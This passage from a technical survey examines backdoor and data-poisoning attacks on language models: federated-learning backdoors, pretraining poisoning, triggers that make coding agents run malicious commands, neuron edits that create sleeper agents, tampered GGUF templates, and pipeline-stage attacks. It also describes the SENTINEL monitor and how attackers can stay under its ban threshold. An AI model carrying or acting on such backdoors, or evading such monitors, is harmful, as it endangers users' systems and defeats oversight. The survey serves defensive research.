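More recent attacks last longer still. *SPA* (2025) reports success above 90% for more than 900 rounds after a 100-round attack on an undefended classifier. With a single malicious client, *DOPA* (2025) kept its success rate close to 100% over 2,000 rounds under FoolsGold and remained effective for up to 1,200 rounds under the trimmed mean. The original method, model replacement, can also persist. When *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark, applied it to two small text models with 10% of clients malicious, success stayed above 95% for all 200 rounds of honest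 training that followed.

### Backdoors in larger language models

In *FedGraph*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune models with about 7 billion parameters. Up to four of the ten clients were malicious. They poisoned half their examples and scaled their updates by a factor of only 1.2. In one test, the attackers wanted the model to insult the user whenever a trigger appeared.

The test included two defences that sort updates into groups and keep only the largest group. One, from Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues' *FLAME* (2021), was also in the earlier comparison of robust rules. The other, *FreqFed* (2023), first applies the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves, and compares only the lowest-frequency waves. The order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary, so "low frequency" has no obvious meaning for a neural network. The transform may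 simply be a convenient way to shorten updates before comparing them.

The table gives attack success rates on Llama 2 7B Chat.

| Trigger | No defence | FLAME | FreqFed | FedGraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "BadMagic" | 71% | 77% | 66% | 0% |
| One of three words | 53% | 71% | 60% | 0% |
| All three words together | 92% | 84% | 94% | 0% |
| "Current year: 2024" | 44% | 49% | 53% | 0% |
| "Discussing OpenAI" | 81% | 88% | 89% | 0% |

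Without the trigger, the insult appeared in at most 6% of answers, so these were real backdoors. In another test, the attackers wanted the trigger to unlock harmful answers. The undefended Llama model complied with 43–57% of harmful requests with the trigger and 40–47% without it. The attackers had mostly weakened its refusals in general rather than planting a backdoor, as in the attacks on instruction tuning described earlier.

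FLAME and FreqFed failed because they rely on honest updates forming a compact majority. The honest clients had different data, so their updates were scattered, while the attackers shared a goal and sent similar updates. In the insult test, FLAME removed 8–31% of malicious updates and 40–61% of honest ones, which can increase the attackers' share of the average.

FedGraph, Chen and colleagues' own defence, links two clients if the cosine of the angle between their updates exceeds 0.8. It then describes each client by its position in the resulting network, including how many links it has. In one round, the four attackers were all linked to one another, and the six honest clients had no links. The honest clients' updates were all different, but their positions were identical, so the server could recognise them as the majority.

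This builds on the same observation as FoolsGold, which Chen and colleagues did not test. It has a similar weakness, because a lone attacker has no accomplice to resemble. FedGraph detected only 30–40% of lone attackers, although their attacks succeeded only about 10% of the time even without a defence. Several attackers could presumably avoid detection by making their updates less alike. The abstract reports attack success rates consistently below 10%, but several of the detailed results are between 15% and 21%.

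The tests of whether FedGraph preserves ordinary performance are also questionable. The undefended model had a perplexity of about 256,000. It would have scored better by giving every token in its vocabulary the same probability, so either the model or the measurement was broken.

Some evidence suggests that LoRA is poor at removing backdoors. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) reports that a backdoor in BERT, a small language model, still worked 99.7% of the time after ordinary LoRA fine-tuning. A modified version of LoRA reduced this to 7.5%. If the same holds in a federation, honest clients that train only adapters may not remove an earlier backdoor.

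The server can be the attacker too. In *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026), a malicious server reconstructs some of the clients' text from their gradients and has other language models turn it into poisoned examples. The attacked Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B answered clean questions almost exactly as well as before. Robust aggregation offers no protection because the attacker runs it. An honest server can also spread a backdoor if it trains on synthetic data from a compromised foundation model. *Securing Federated Learning against Backdoor Threats with Foundation Model Integration* (Bi and Li, 2024) points out that the clients' updates then show no anomaly.

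### Honest clients with tainted data

*Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) considers a scenario with no malicious participants. An attacker publishes poisoned examples online or contributes them to a crowdsourced collection, and honest clients download them. One possible source is WildChat, the conversation collection that Ye and colleagues used as honest data in their experiments.

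Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B to answer trivia questions, using LoRA with r = 4. Ten clients with similar data trained for 100 rounds. The trigger was either the ordinary word "Firstly" or a meaningless string such as "tq".

When 2% of every client's examples were poisoned, the attack success rate exceeded 70%. At 6% it was about 95%, and accuracy on clean questions fell only slightly. *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (2025) reports success rates of 85–89% when a single party trained with LoRA on data that was 2% poisoned. The models and tasks differed, but joint training evidently doesn't weaken the attack much when every client has poisoned data.

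Spreading poisoned examples across more clients seems to help the attacker. When 10% of the examples at four of the ten clients were poisoned, or 4% of all the data, the attack succeeded a little over 60% of the time. It succeeded more often when half as many poisoned examples were spread across all ten clients. When only one client had poisoned examples, it succeeded less than 1% of the time.

### The backdoor as a signal

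Zhao and colleagues explain these results by treating the backdoor as a signal that adds up across clients. Every affected client's update contains a component in roughly the same direction, so averaging preserves it. They estimate this direction by subtracting the mean update of the clean clients from that of the affected clients, then scaling the result to length one:

$$v = \frac{\bar{\Delta}_{\text{aff}} - \bar{\Delta}_{\text{clean}}}{\lVert \bar{\Delta}_{\text{aff}} - \bar{\Delta}_{\text{clean}} \rVert}$$

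The backdoor signal-to-noise ratio (BSNR) compares the part of the combined update Δ that lies along v with everything else:

$$\text{BSNR} = \frac{(v \cdot \Delta)^2}{\lVert \Delta - (v \cdot \Delta)\,v \rVert^2}$$

If the combined update moves the model 3 units along v and 4 units at right angles to it, the ratio is 9/16, or about 0.56. Most of the "noise" in the denominator is useful learning.

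The ratio rises at first because the model gets the triggered examples wrong, which produces large gradients. It peaks when the model is learning the backdoor fastest, then decays because the model now gives the attacker's answer and the poisoned examples produce smaller gradients. A low ratio late in training therefore doesn't show that the model is safe, since the backdoor may already be complete. If a server began inspecting updates at that stage, those from affected clients would look much like those from clean ones.

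The peak came earlier as the share of affected clients grew. The measured peak was highest when about half the clients were affected, then fell even though the backdoor was getting stronger. Zhao and colleagues attribute the fall to there being fewer clean clients, which makes their mean an unreliable reference.

The ratio helps explain the attack but can't be used to detect it, because calculating it requires knowing which clients are affected. It is also undefined when every client has some poisoned data, since there is no clean group to subtract.

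### When the majority is tainted

Zhao and colleagues then varied the share of affected clients and tested three defences. While clean clients were in the majority, Krum and FreqFed kept the attack success rate close to zero and lowered accuracy by only 1–2%. FoundationFL did not help; the attack success rate rose with the number of affected clients, as it did without a defence. All three defences failed once affected clients outnumbered clean ones.

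Krum and FreqFed both assume that most updates are clean. Neither depends on a client's intent, so a minority of honest clients with bad data is no harder to exclude than a minority of attackers. The honest clients may be easier to exclude, because they don't disguise their updates. When Nguyen and colleagues tested Krum against attackers who disguised theirs, the backdoor worked 100% of the time on all three datasets.

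If most clients have downloaded the same tainted collection, the assumption is false and the defence may discard the clean updates as outliers. The abstract describes existing defences as "fundamentally ineffective", which is fair for that case but too strong for the tests with a clean majority.

FreqFed's success here also seems to conflict with its failure in Chen and colleagues' experiments, where six of ten clients were honest. The most likely explanation is that the clients' data differed between the studies. Zhao and colleagues gave all clients similar data, so clean updates formed a compact group. Chen and colleagues gave their clients texts of different lengths, and their attackers poisoned a larger share of examples. Neither study varied these factors for FreqFed, so this explanation is a guess.

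Filtering the data on each client is more promising here than against malicious clients. A filter could catch a strange trigger string or a suspicious link in the answer. It would have more trouble if the trigger were an ordinary word such as "Firstly" and the answer recommended one brand over another.

### What the guarantees cover

FLAME's theoretical case rests on differential privacy, a guarantee that limits how much one record can change the result of training. Adding or removing a record may change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. If poisoned records can hardly affect the model, they can't plant a backdoor. FLAME clips updates to length S and adds noise to each parameter with standard deviation

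$$\sigma = \lambda S, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2 \ln \frac{1.25}{\delta}}$$

Nguyen and colleagues prove their result only for linear models. For neural networks they rely on experiments, with models of about 0.4 to 20 million parameters and fewer than half the clients malicious. In those experiments, FLAME cut the success rate of a split-trigger attack from 94% to 3% and that of a rare-input attack from 43% to 4%.

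The guarantee would be hard to keep for a language model. With ε = 3 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the formula gives a λ of about 1.8. The adapter in Chen and colleagues' experiments has 16.8 million parameters, so the total length of the noise would be about 1.8 × √16,800,000, or more than 7,000, times that of the longest update that clipping permits. When Chen and colleagues tried standard noise with the same ε and δ, it stopped every backdoor, but the model produced gibberish. With FLAME's own noise settings, the backdoors still had success rates of 47–87%.

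Even with that much noise, the formal guarantee covers one record. For ten poisoned records, the factor e^ε becomes e^(10ε), which is about ten trillion when ε = 3.

*CRFL* (2021) is a certified defence that clips the model's parameters and adds noise during training, then adds noise again when the model is used and combines the predictions. For a particular input and an attack of limited strength, it can certify that the model gives the same label as one trained without the attack. *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) found that adding more noise allows more inputs to be certified but reduces accuracy.

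Another certified method trains separate models on different subsets of clients and takes a vote, so a few malicious clients can influence only some of the votes. It needs hundreds of models, and the 2023 study left it out of its tests because of the computation required. Those tests used image classifiers, which need one vote per image, while a chatbot would need one for every token it writes.

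## Backdoors that arrive with a downloaded model, adapter or dataset

Most defences against backdoors look for clients that behave differently from the rest. They don't help if the backdoor was already in the model when joint training began, because then every honest client carries it.

Suppose the server starts from w₀ = w_clean + b, where b is the change a supplier made to insert a backdoor. Client i learns u_i from its own data and sends back the difference:

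$$\Delta_i = (w_0 + u_i) - w_0 = u_i$$

The backdoor cancels out of the updates, so no rule that examines them can find it. Comparing whole models fails too, because b shifts them all equally and leaves the distances between them unchanged. Robust aggregation can even protect the backdoor, because if one client discovers the trigger and trains against it, that client's update looks unusual and Krum may well discard it.

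Honest training doesn't reliably remove b either, because honest data rarely contains the trigger. With LoRA, b stays unchanged in the frozen matrix W, and the adapter could cancel it only by chance. This fits the earlier finding that ordinary LoRA fine-tuning left a backdoor in BERT almost intact.

### Synthetic data from a compromised model

A server that lacks suitable public data can have a foundation model generate some. Li, Wu and Wang (2024), in *Foundation Models in Federated Learning*, studied an attacker who can insert instructions into the server's requests to that model. The attack has four steps:

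- The inserted instructions include examples with a trigger and a wrong label, which the foundation model imitates. GPT-4 wrote the news texts and DALL-E drew the pictures, 10,000 examples per dataset. The trigger appeared in 20% of the examples in every class except the attacker's target.
- The server trains a small classifier on this data and sends it to the clients.
- The clients fine-tune the classifier on their own clean data and return it.
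- The server averages the returned models and trains the result on the synthetic data again, partly to match the clients' predictions and partly to match the labels. The last two steps repeat for 50 rounds.

The table gives the range of attack success rates over federations with 5 to 100 clients, some with similar data and some without.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
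| None | 92–96% | 82–90% | 71–79% |
| Norm clipping | 71–96% | 46–82% | 67–79% |
| Clipping and noise | 69–96% | 44–82% | 39–51% |
| Krum | 84–96% | 79–90% | 64–76% |
| Pruning | 63–87% | 62–84% | 38–71% |

Pruning, which removes neurons that clean data doesn't activate, worked best overall. Adding noise did better on most of the text tests but lowered accuracy by 9 to 17 points. A conventional attack through a malicious client had a success rate of at most 8% when only some clients joined each round, and 20–64% when all of them did. An earlier paper from 2023, *Backdoor Threats from Compromised Foundation Models to Federated Learning*, also reported that backdoors introduced through a compromised foundation model evade existing defences.

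However, the attack lasts mainly because the server keeps reinserting the backdoor, and the poisoned starting model matters less. When the server used poisoned data only to create the starting model, the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 faded to about 10%. When it used poisoned data only in the later rounds, the success rate reached 80% after 40 rounds.

A server can also inspect synthetic data, which it can't do with clients' private data. About 18% of the CIFAR-10 pictures had the trigger and a wrong label, so a random sample of 20 would contain at least one of them 98% of the time. Li, Wu and Wang got success rates above 80% only when the poisoned share of each class exceeded 10%, so the attacker couldn't easily avoid detection by poisoning fewer pictures.

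### How many documents an attacker needs

A base model can carry a backdoor even if its developer is honest, because developers train on web text that anyone can publish. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute measured how much text an attacker would have to supply. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens, which taught the model to write gibberish after the trigger.

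At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant the backdoor, but 100 were not. The largest models needed no more poisoned documents than the smallest, despite training on over 20 times as much clean text. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

This makes percentages a poor measure of the threat. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the dilution. Another likely reason is that clean text doesn't contain the trigger, so adding more of it doesn't contradict what the model learned about the trigger. The team found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the attack's success.

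The result has important limits. Gibberish is probably one of the easiest behaviours to teach, and it does little harm. In another test, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened that backdoor. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether pretraining backdoors survive the instruction and safety training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Covenant-72B is more than five times the size of their largest model, so the figure of 250 may not apply to it.

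### From gibberish to commands

In a follow-up, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour and included the training that follows pretraining. They trained three Qwen3 models on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned, then used clean data to turn the models into agents, which carry out tasks by running commands on the user's computer. The backdoor made an agent download and run a program of the attacker's choice.

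One trigger was a rare string of symbols, which the attacker has to put where the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing the name "anthropic", which a user's own request might supply. The table shows how often the backdoor worked after all the clean training.

| Parameters | File path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

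These figures count a prompt as a success if any of 32 tries produced the command, so 92.7% could mean as little as 8% per try. That would still be a serious problem for an agent that encounters the trigger many times a day. The increase with model size is also worrying, although the largest of these models is small by current standards.

However, the attack needed far more than 250 documents. Poisoning 0.1% of the text took about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the command on 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. The number of documents an attacker needs evidently depends heavily on the behaviour and the trigger.

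Hu and colleagues also compared two kinds of poisoned document. Some showed a sample conversation in which an assistant obeyed the trigger. Others only stated the rule in prose, for example in a note about a routine software fix. With the file-path trigger, the prose documents worked on 92.7% of prompts and the sample conversations on 3.2%. This makes poisoned training data harder to filter, because the more effective documents look like ordinary technical writing.

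### Poisoned checkpoints for coding agents

An attacker can avoid the filters by publishing a finished checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's parameters. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray*, Microsoft's account of attacks on coding agents, that either a poisoned dataset or a poisoned checkpoint can lead an agent to run malicious code.

In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters on about 2,400 solved coding tasks, plus poisoned versions of some of them. When the backdoor's trigger appeared in something the agent read, such as a file, the agent issued a command that deleted the user's work, leaked the user's later commands or gave the attacker access to the computer.

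In unfamiliar software projects, the attack never succeeded when the number of poisoned examples was 10% of the number of clean ones or less. It succeeded 33–63% of the time at 25% and 84–95% at 50%. Syros and colleagues also added an untriggered copy of each poisoned example, to stop the backdoor from firing by accident. If ρ is the ratio of poisoned to clean examples, the poisoned share of the whole training set is

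$$\frac{\rho}{1 + 2\rho}$$

For ρ = 0.5, this is a quarter.

Slipping that many bad examples into a shared dataset would be hard, especially because the model's written reasoning in them openly acknowledges the trigger, which makes them easy to spot. Without that reasoning, the attack's success rate in unfamiliar projects fell to 1% or less. Someone who publishes a checkpoint doesn't have this problem, because nobody else has to see the training data. But the backdoored model also learns to acknowledge the trigger in its reasoning when it attacks, so software that monitors the reasoning might catch it.

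The poisoning reduced the models' coding ability, and a short run of reinforcement learning on clean tasks restored much of it. On one benchmark, the smaller model's score fell from 31.0% to 24.1% and then rose to 35.6%, higher than before the attack. Meanwhile, the attack success rate rose from 94.8% to 96.2%. A federation that chose its base model by benchmark score could therefore prefer the backdoored version.

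Some backdoors require no training. Zeng, Severi and colleagues, in *Lazare, veni foras*, rewrote a few dormant neurons, which normally contribute almost nothing to a model's output. Each edited neuron responds to the trigger by promoting one token of the attacker's command, so a seven-token command needs about seven neurons. Editing seven neurons in Nemotron-Terminal-8B produced a backdoor that fired in at least 98.8% of triggered tests and in none of the harmless ones. Success on the larger Qwen3.6-27B was 51% or 84%, depending on how much data the researchers used to fit the edit. Kobie (2026) reports in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that Microsoft has not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

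### Adapters and merged models

An adapter can carry a backdoor while the base model stays clean. People often combine several adapters, for example one for medical vocabulary and one for a writing style:

$$W' = W + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lambda_k A_k B_k$$

If the user adds the adapters together, every λ is 1 and the malicious correction keeps its full strength. Averaging the products reduces it to 1/K of that strength, and averaging the factors separately reduces it to 1/K².

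A backdoor weakened by averaging may still work. Suppose a malicious adapter raises the score of the attacker's chosen token by 6, and the model outputs that token if its score rises by at least 2. Averaging the adapter with one clean adapter leaves an increase of 3, so the backdoor still works, but averaging it with three leaves only 1.5. Real models are not this linear, and the other adapters may also raise or lower that token's score. An attacker who expects averaging can scale up the adapter's update in advance, as in model replacement.

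The closest recent measurement is a federated test by Zhao and colleagues. Averaging suppressed a backdoor when one client in ten was tainted, but not when four in ten were. Those clients averaged their adapters every round and kept training, so merging finished adapters once could turn out differently. Still, merging is a risky defence, particularly if several of the adapters were trained on the same tainted dataset.

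### Malicious files with harmless weights

A downloaded model can also harm its user without any backdoor in its weights. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan on 26 November 2026 of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The scan found five malicious models, which had been downloaded 2,428 times in total. Fewer people may have been affected, because one person can download a model several times.

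All five used GGUF, a file format for running models on a personal computer. Besides the weights, a GGUF file contains a chat template, a small program that formats the conversation before it is passed to the model. The attackers altered the templates to add instructions that the user never sees. In two of the models, they also hid a malicious program after the end of the weights, in a part of the file that the loading software doesn't read.

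Retraining such a model would not remove the extra material, and testing its weights would not detect it. Rebuilding the file without it fixes the problem and leaves the weights unchanged. Another format, Safetensors, does not allow data after the weights, but models in that format can still come with a malicious template.

Five in 3.27 million is reassuring only about this type of attack. The scanner, which Düzgün developed and is promoting, looks for suspicious templates and hidden data, so the result doesn't show how many of the other repositories contain backdoored weights.

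### What signatures, records and scans can show

A digital signature shows who published a file and that nobody has changed it since. It would expose a copy of a well-known model with seven rewritten neurons, but not a backdoor that the publisher put there or failed to notice. The signature only helps if the user's software checks it. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes a flaw in four major coding agents, which let users pin a plugin to a reviewed version but never verified that the code they received matched it. Pinning a model to an exact version and verifying the match would have helped against one of the Hugging Face attackers, who rewrote the templates after uploading the models.

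Provenance records list a model's training data, base model and later changes. They are most useful after someone finds a problem, because they show which other models might share it. They don't show that the data was clean. An accurate record of a web collection would include the 250 poisoned documents along with the rest. Banerjee notes in a post on AI integrity that poisoned examples may leave no obvious traces in the finished model.

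Scanning the weights can find some backdoors. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that frontier agents can spot the unusual edits to dormant neurons. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, defences that an agent had built flagged 91.4% of edited checkpoints and 9.7% of clean ones, without a clean copy for comparison. If one checkpoint in 1,000 had such an edit, more than 99% of the alarms would be false. This kind of scan is better for choosing which models to examine closely than for deciding whether they have a backdoor. It also targets only one method of attack, and a backdoor added by ordinary fine-tuning may not leave the same traces.

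Searching for the trigger is harder because a backdoored model behaves normally under almost all conditions, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁵ possible triggers of just three tokens, so a search can't try them all and has to rely on clues. Finding a trigger proves that the model has a backdoor, but a failed search is only weak evidence that it doesn't.

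A backdoor's trigger may be the style of the user's code, as in *Poison with Style* (2026), which leaves no fixed string to find. For one class of security flaw, the poisoned model wrote vulnerable code 90.9% of the time when the style matched and 5.8% of the time when it didn't, compared with 3.4% for the original model without the trigger. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) focuses on the vulnerable code that an attacker wants the model to write, rather than on the trigger.

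Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to control what an agent can do. The user can run it in an isolated environment, give it few privileges and require approval for risky commands. These precautions work even if nobody knows the trigger or where the backdoor came from. They work less well against a model that writes subtly vulnerable code, because the harm comes later, when somebody runs the code.

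## Attacks by participants who hold some of the layers

Robust aggregation depends on comparing updates that estimate the same thing, and pipeline parallelism produces few such updates. Each stage sends activations and gradients that its neighbours use directly in their own calculations. Lu, Dai and colleagues (2024) point out in *Position* that most projects with limited hardware run a single pipeline, so no other participant computes values that could be compared with a stage's output.

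Even when many workers share a stage, as in Pluralis-8B, each one processes different text, so honest workers send different activations. Taking a median wouldn't help, because the next stage needs the activations for one particular text, and a median across several texts doesn't correspond to any of them. A robust aggregation rule such as Krum could protect the periodic averaging of parameters within a stage, but not the data sent between stages.

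### How one fault spreads

Let a_s be the activations that leave stage s, and θ_s the stage's parameters:

$$a_s = f_s(a_{s-1}; \theta_s)$$

On the way back, stage s receives g_s, the gradient of the loss with respect to a_s, and uses it twice:

$$\nabla_{\theta_s} L = \left(\frac{\partial a_s}{\partial \theta_s}\right)^{\top} g_s, \qquad g_{s-1} = \left(\frac{\partial a_s}{\partial a_{s-1}}\right)^{\top} g_s$$

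The first result updates the stage's own parameters, and the second goes to the stage before it. A false activation changes everything that later stages compute, including the loss, so the gradients are wrong for every stage. A false gradient reaches only the earlier stages, until their damaged parameters produce bad activations.

Suppose each of three stages multiplies its input by a single parameter, currently 1. The input is 1, the target is 1.2, and the loss is half the squared error. The output is 1 and each parameter has a gradient of −0.2, so training raises all three slightly. If the second stage sends −1 instead of 1, the output becomes −1, which misses the target by 2.2. The third stage's gradient is now +2.2, so it lowers its parameter when it should raise it. The first stage's gradient is −2.2, so it raises its parameter 11 times as much as it should. The first and third stages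 computed their gradients correctly, but anyone who inspected their updates would probably blame them.

### Flipped signs and random noise

Lu and colleagues' forward attack does the same thing to real models. A malicious stage multiplies its activations by −1 before sending them, which leaves their length unchanged, so a limit on length wouldn't catch it. In the backward attack, the stage sends random numbers instead of the gradient. The attacker can hold any stage except the first and last, which belong to whoever supplies the training text.

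*Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models* (Lu, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, gives detailed results for models fine-tuned in six stages. The table shows some of the perplexities (lower is better) when the attacker tampered with 30% or 70% of the training steps.

| Model and text | No attack | Signs flipped, 30% | Signs flipped, 70% | Noise, 30% | Noise, 70% |
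|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-350M, WikiText | 30 | 25 | 52 | 28 | 2,128 |
| OPT-350M, OpenWebText | 41 | 38 | 3,578 | 355 | 3,584 |
| GPT-2 1.5B, paper abstracts | 35 | 29 | 843 | 23 | 275 |
| GPT-2 1.5B, OpenWebText | 53 | 989 | 3,226 | 105 | 2,065 |

At 70%, the attacks usually destroyed the model. At 30%, the results were erratic, and the attacked model did better than the clean one in seven of the 12 tests. Lu and colleagues suspect that the clean models had overfitted, or learned their training text too closely, because the experiments left out a standard precaution against it. That makes the clean models a poor baseline, so the smaller differences in the table don't mean much.

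In their remedy, each stage keeps a copy of its predecessor's layers and repeats the predecessor's work. This exposes any false output, but the checking uses much of the network's computing power.

### A backdoor in one stage

Anyone who tracks the loss would notice an attack that ruins the model, even without knowing which stage caused it. Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, showed that the holder of one stage can also plant a backdoor, which is much harder to notice. They divided Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct into four stages of four layers each, gave the second stage to the attacker, and fine-tuned the model on conversations about finance that the attacker couldn't read or change. The attacker aimed to make the model comply with harmful requests whenever the prompt contained a trigger word.

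The attack relies on all participants starting from the same public model. Before joint training begins, the attacker takes a private copy of that model and trains only the layers it expects to hold, using examples that pair the trigger with a harmful answer. The difference between the trained layers and the original ones contains the backdoor. During joint training, the attacker adds this difference to its own layers a little at a time and otherwise follows the training procedure.

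An attacker who holds only four layers in the middle of the model can apparently implant a backdoor. The activations from the layers below represent every word of the prompt, including the trigger. The layers above change little during fine-tuning, so they presumably still respond to the altered activations much as they did in the attacker's private copy.

With the trigger, the share of harmful requests that the model answered safely fell from 80% to 6%. The loss on finance conversations barely changed. After Ersoy and colleagues gave the model further safety training, the backdoor still worked on about 60% of harmful requests. The same training erased a version of the backdoor that the attacker had inserted all at once.

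It is unclear why the gradual version lasted longer. Making the changes in instalments may have given the other stages time to adapt to the altered layers. Timing could also explain the difference, because the all-at-once version went in at the very start, so later fine-tuning had more time to weaken it.

The experiment covers one small model and one kind of training data, and the attacker was the only worker on the second stage. If many workers shared a stage, averaging their parameters would dilute one worker's change, as it dilutes a backdoor that a single client sends in federated learning. The attacker also has to know which layers it will get, or prepare a separate change for every possible stage. It also needs a finished base model to practise on, so the method threatens fine-tuning more than training from scratch.

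### How SENTINEL checks the traffic

Ersoy and colleagues tested no defence that operates during training. *SENTINEL*, by Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues at Pluralis Research (2026), describes the most developed such defence for pipelines. It is designed to check the workers' computations without repeating them. All traffic between stages passes through trusted programs called verifiers, which do so little computing that they can run without a GPU. In a network like Pluralis-8B's, the trainers could act as verifiers.

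Each verifier keeps a running average of the activations that leave a stage:

$$m_t = \beta \, m_{t-1} + (1 - \beta) \, \bar{h}_t$$

Here h̄_t is the mean of the activations from all workers on that stage at step t, and β is 0.9. If the running average for an entry is 2.0 and the new mean is 3.0, the average moves to 2.1. A second running average, with β = 0.8, tracks the gradients. Both need a warm-up of about 1,000 steps with only honest workers before checking starts.

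The verifier then measures how far each worker's latest activations are from the previous running average, in four ways:

- The mean absolute difference between corresponding entries.
- The squared distance after rescaling both vectors to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
- The share of entries whose signs differ.
- The sliced Wasserstein distance, which projects both sets of numbers onto random directions and measures how much one would have to move to match the other.

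For example, if a worker sends (1, −2, 3, 1) and the running average is (1, −1, 2, −1), the mean absolute difference is 1 and one of the four signs differs.

Because normal distances vary between stages and change during training, the verifier sets its thresholds from recent honest values. It takes the distances from the last 100 steps and finds their quartiles: a quarter of the distances lie below q₁, half below q₂ and three quarters below q₃. It flags a worker whose distance Γ satisfies

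$$|\Gamma - q_2| \geq k\,(q_3 - q_1)$$

The multiplier k starts at 1.5, and the software adjusts it to keep false alarms at a chosen rate, such as 1%. If the quartiles are 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, the normal range runs from 0.4 to 1.6. A distance can therefore be suspiciously small or large, and the lower limit should catch a lazy worker that sends back something close to the average. A single abnormal distance out of the four triggers a flag. The verifier leaves flagged values out of the running average so they can't shift the reference point.

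An alarm at one stage may set off others at later stages, as the three-stage example suggests. When a verifier flags a worker, it therefore alerts the verifiers downstream. They leave that batch out of their statistics and label any further alarms as tainted by an upstream fault, so honest workers aren't blamed. In the backward pass, the verifiers send the stored average gradient instead of the real one, so training continues and the attacker gets no hint that anything has changed.

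The network bans a worker after five violations, or immediately if a distance is 100 times the threshold. A run of 100 clean steps removes one violation from the worker's record. This protects honest workers that have an occasional bad batch, but an attacker could tamper once every 101 steps and never reach five violations, even though the verifiers would catch each attempt.

### How well it works

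Dolatabadi and colleagues mostly trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters on 128 workers, arranged as 16 stages with eight workers each. In the main test, two of the eight workers on a stage were malicious, and a quarter of the attackers were active at a time. Precision is the share of banned workers that were really malicious, and recall is the share of malicious workers that the system banned. The F1 score combines the two:

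$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The table gives F1 and the final loss for a selection of the attacks.

| Attack | F1 | Loss with SENTINEL | Loss without |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.82 | 3.82 |
| Activations replaced by zeros | 100% | 3.81 | 11.76 |
| Signs of activations flipped | 100% | 3.82 | 4.11 |
| Activations from 100 steps ago | 94% | 3.84 | 7.68 |
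| Gradients from 100 steps ago | 100% | 3.83 | 10.16 |
| Gradients with subtle noise | 88% | 3.94 | 4.18 |
| Signs of gradients flipped | 0% | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| A random 1% of gradient signs flipped | 0% | 3.99 | 3.98 |

A model that gives every token in Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 the same probability has a loss of 11.76, so sending zeros stopped the model from learning anything. Flipping signs did much less damage here than in Lu and colleagues' experiments, probably because only a few workers were attacking at any moment. The subtle noise stays within the range of values that honest workers send, an idea from Baruch and colleagues. SENTINEL took about 200 steps to ban the attackers who used it, compared with six or seven for the cruder attacks on activations.

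SENTINEL missed every attack that flipped the signs of gradients. Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that attacks it misses do little harm, and prove that undetected tampering can move the final model by at most a distance proportional to the threshold. The measured harm was modest but not negligible. The loss was 3.99 instead of 3.82, which makes perplexity nearly a fifth higher.

When the verifiers compared workers with the current step's mean instead of the running average, more than three quarters of the workers they banned were honest, and the final loss was 6.25. Against a mixture of attacks, the four distances together reached an F1 of 88%, compared with 79% for the best single distance.

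The introduction reports F1 scores consistently above 90%, and the conclusion reports scores above 85%, but some results are lower. With three malicious workers out of eight on each stage and a mixture of attacks, F1 was 87–90% on three datasets. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters and 176 workers, had an F1 of 80% because SENTINEL missed almost a third of the attackers. The model's final loss was still close to that of an undisturbed run (3.71 compared with 3.67). On a 1.2-billion-parameter model, SENTINEL found every worker that sent old activations, but five of every eight workers it banned were honest, which would be a serious problem for a network that depends on volunteers.

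### What SENTINEL assumes

The verifiers and the workers on the first and last stages must be trustworthy. Pluralis-8B roughly meets this requirement, because Pluralis ran those two stages itself. The workers must also be honest during the warm-up, which is manageable if the organiser supplies the machines for the first thousand steps. A network with no trusted organiser would have more trouble meeting all three requirements.

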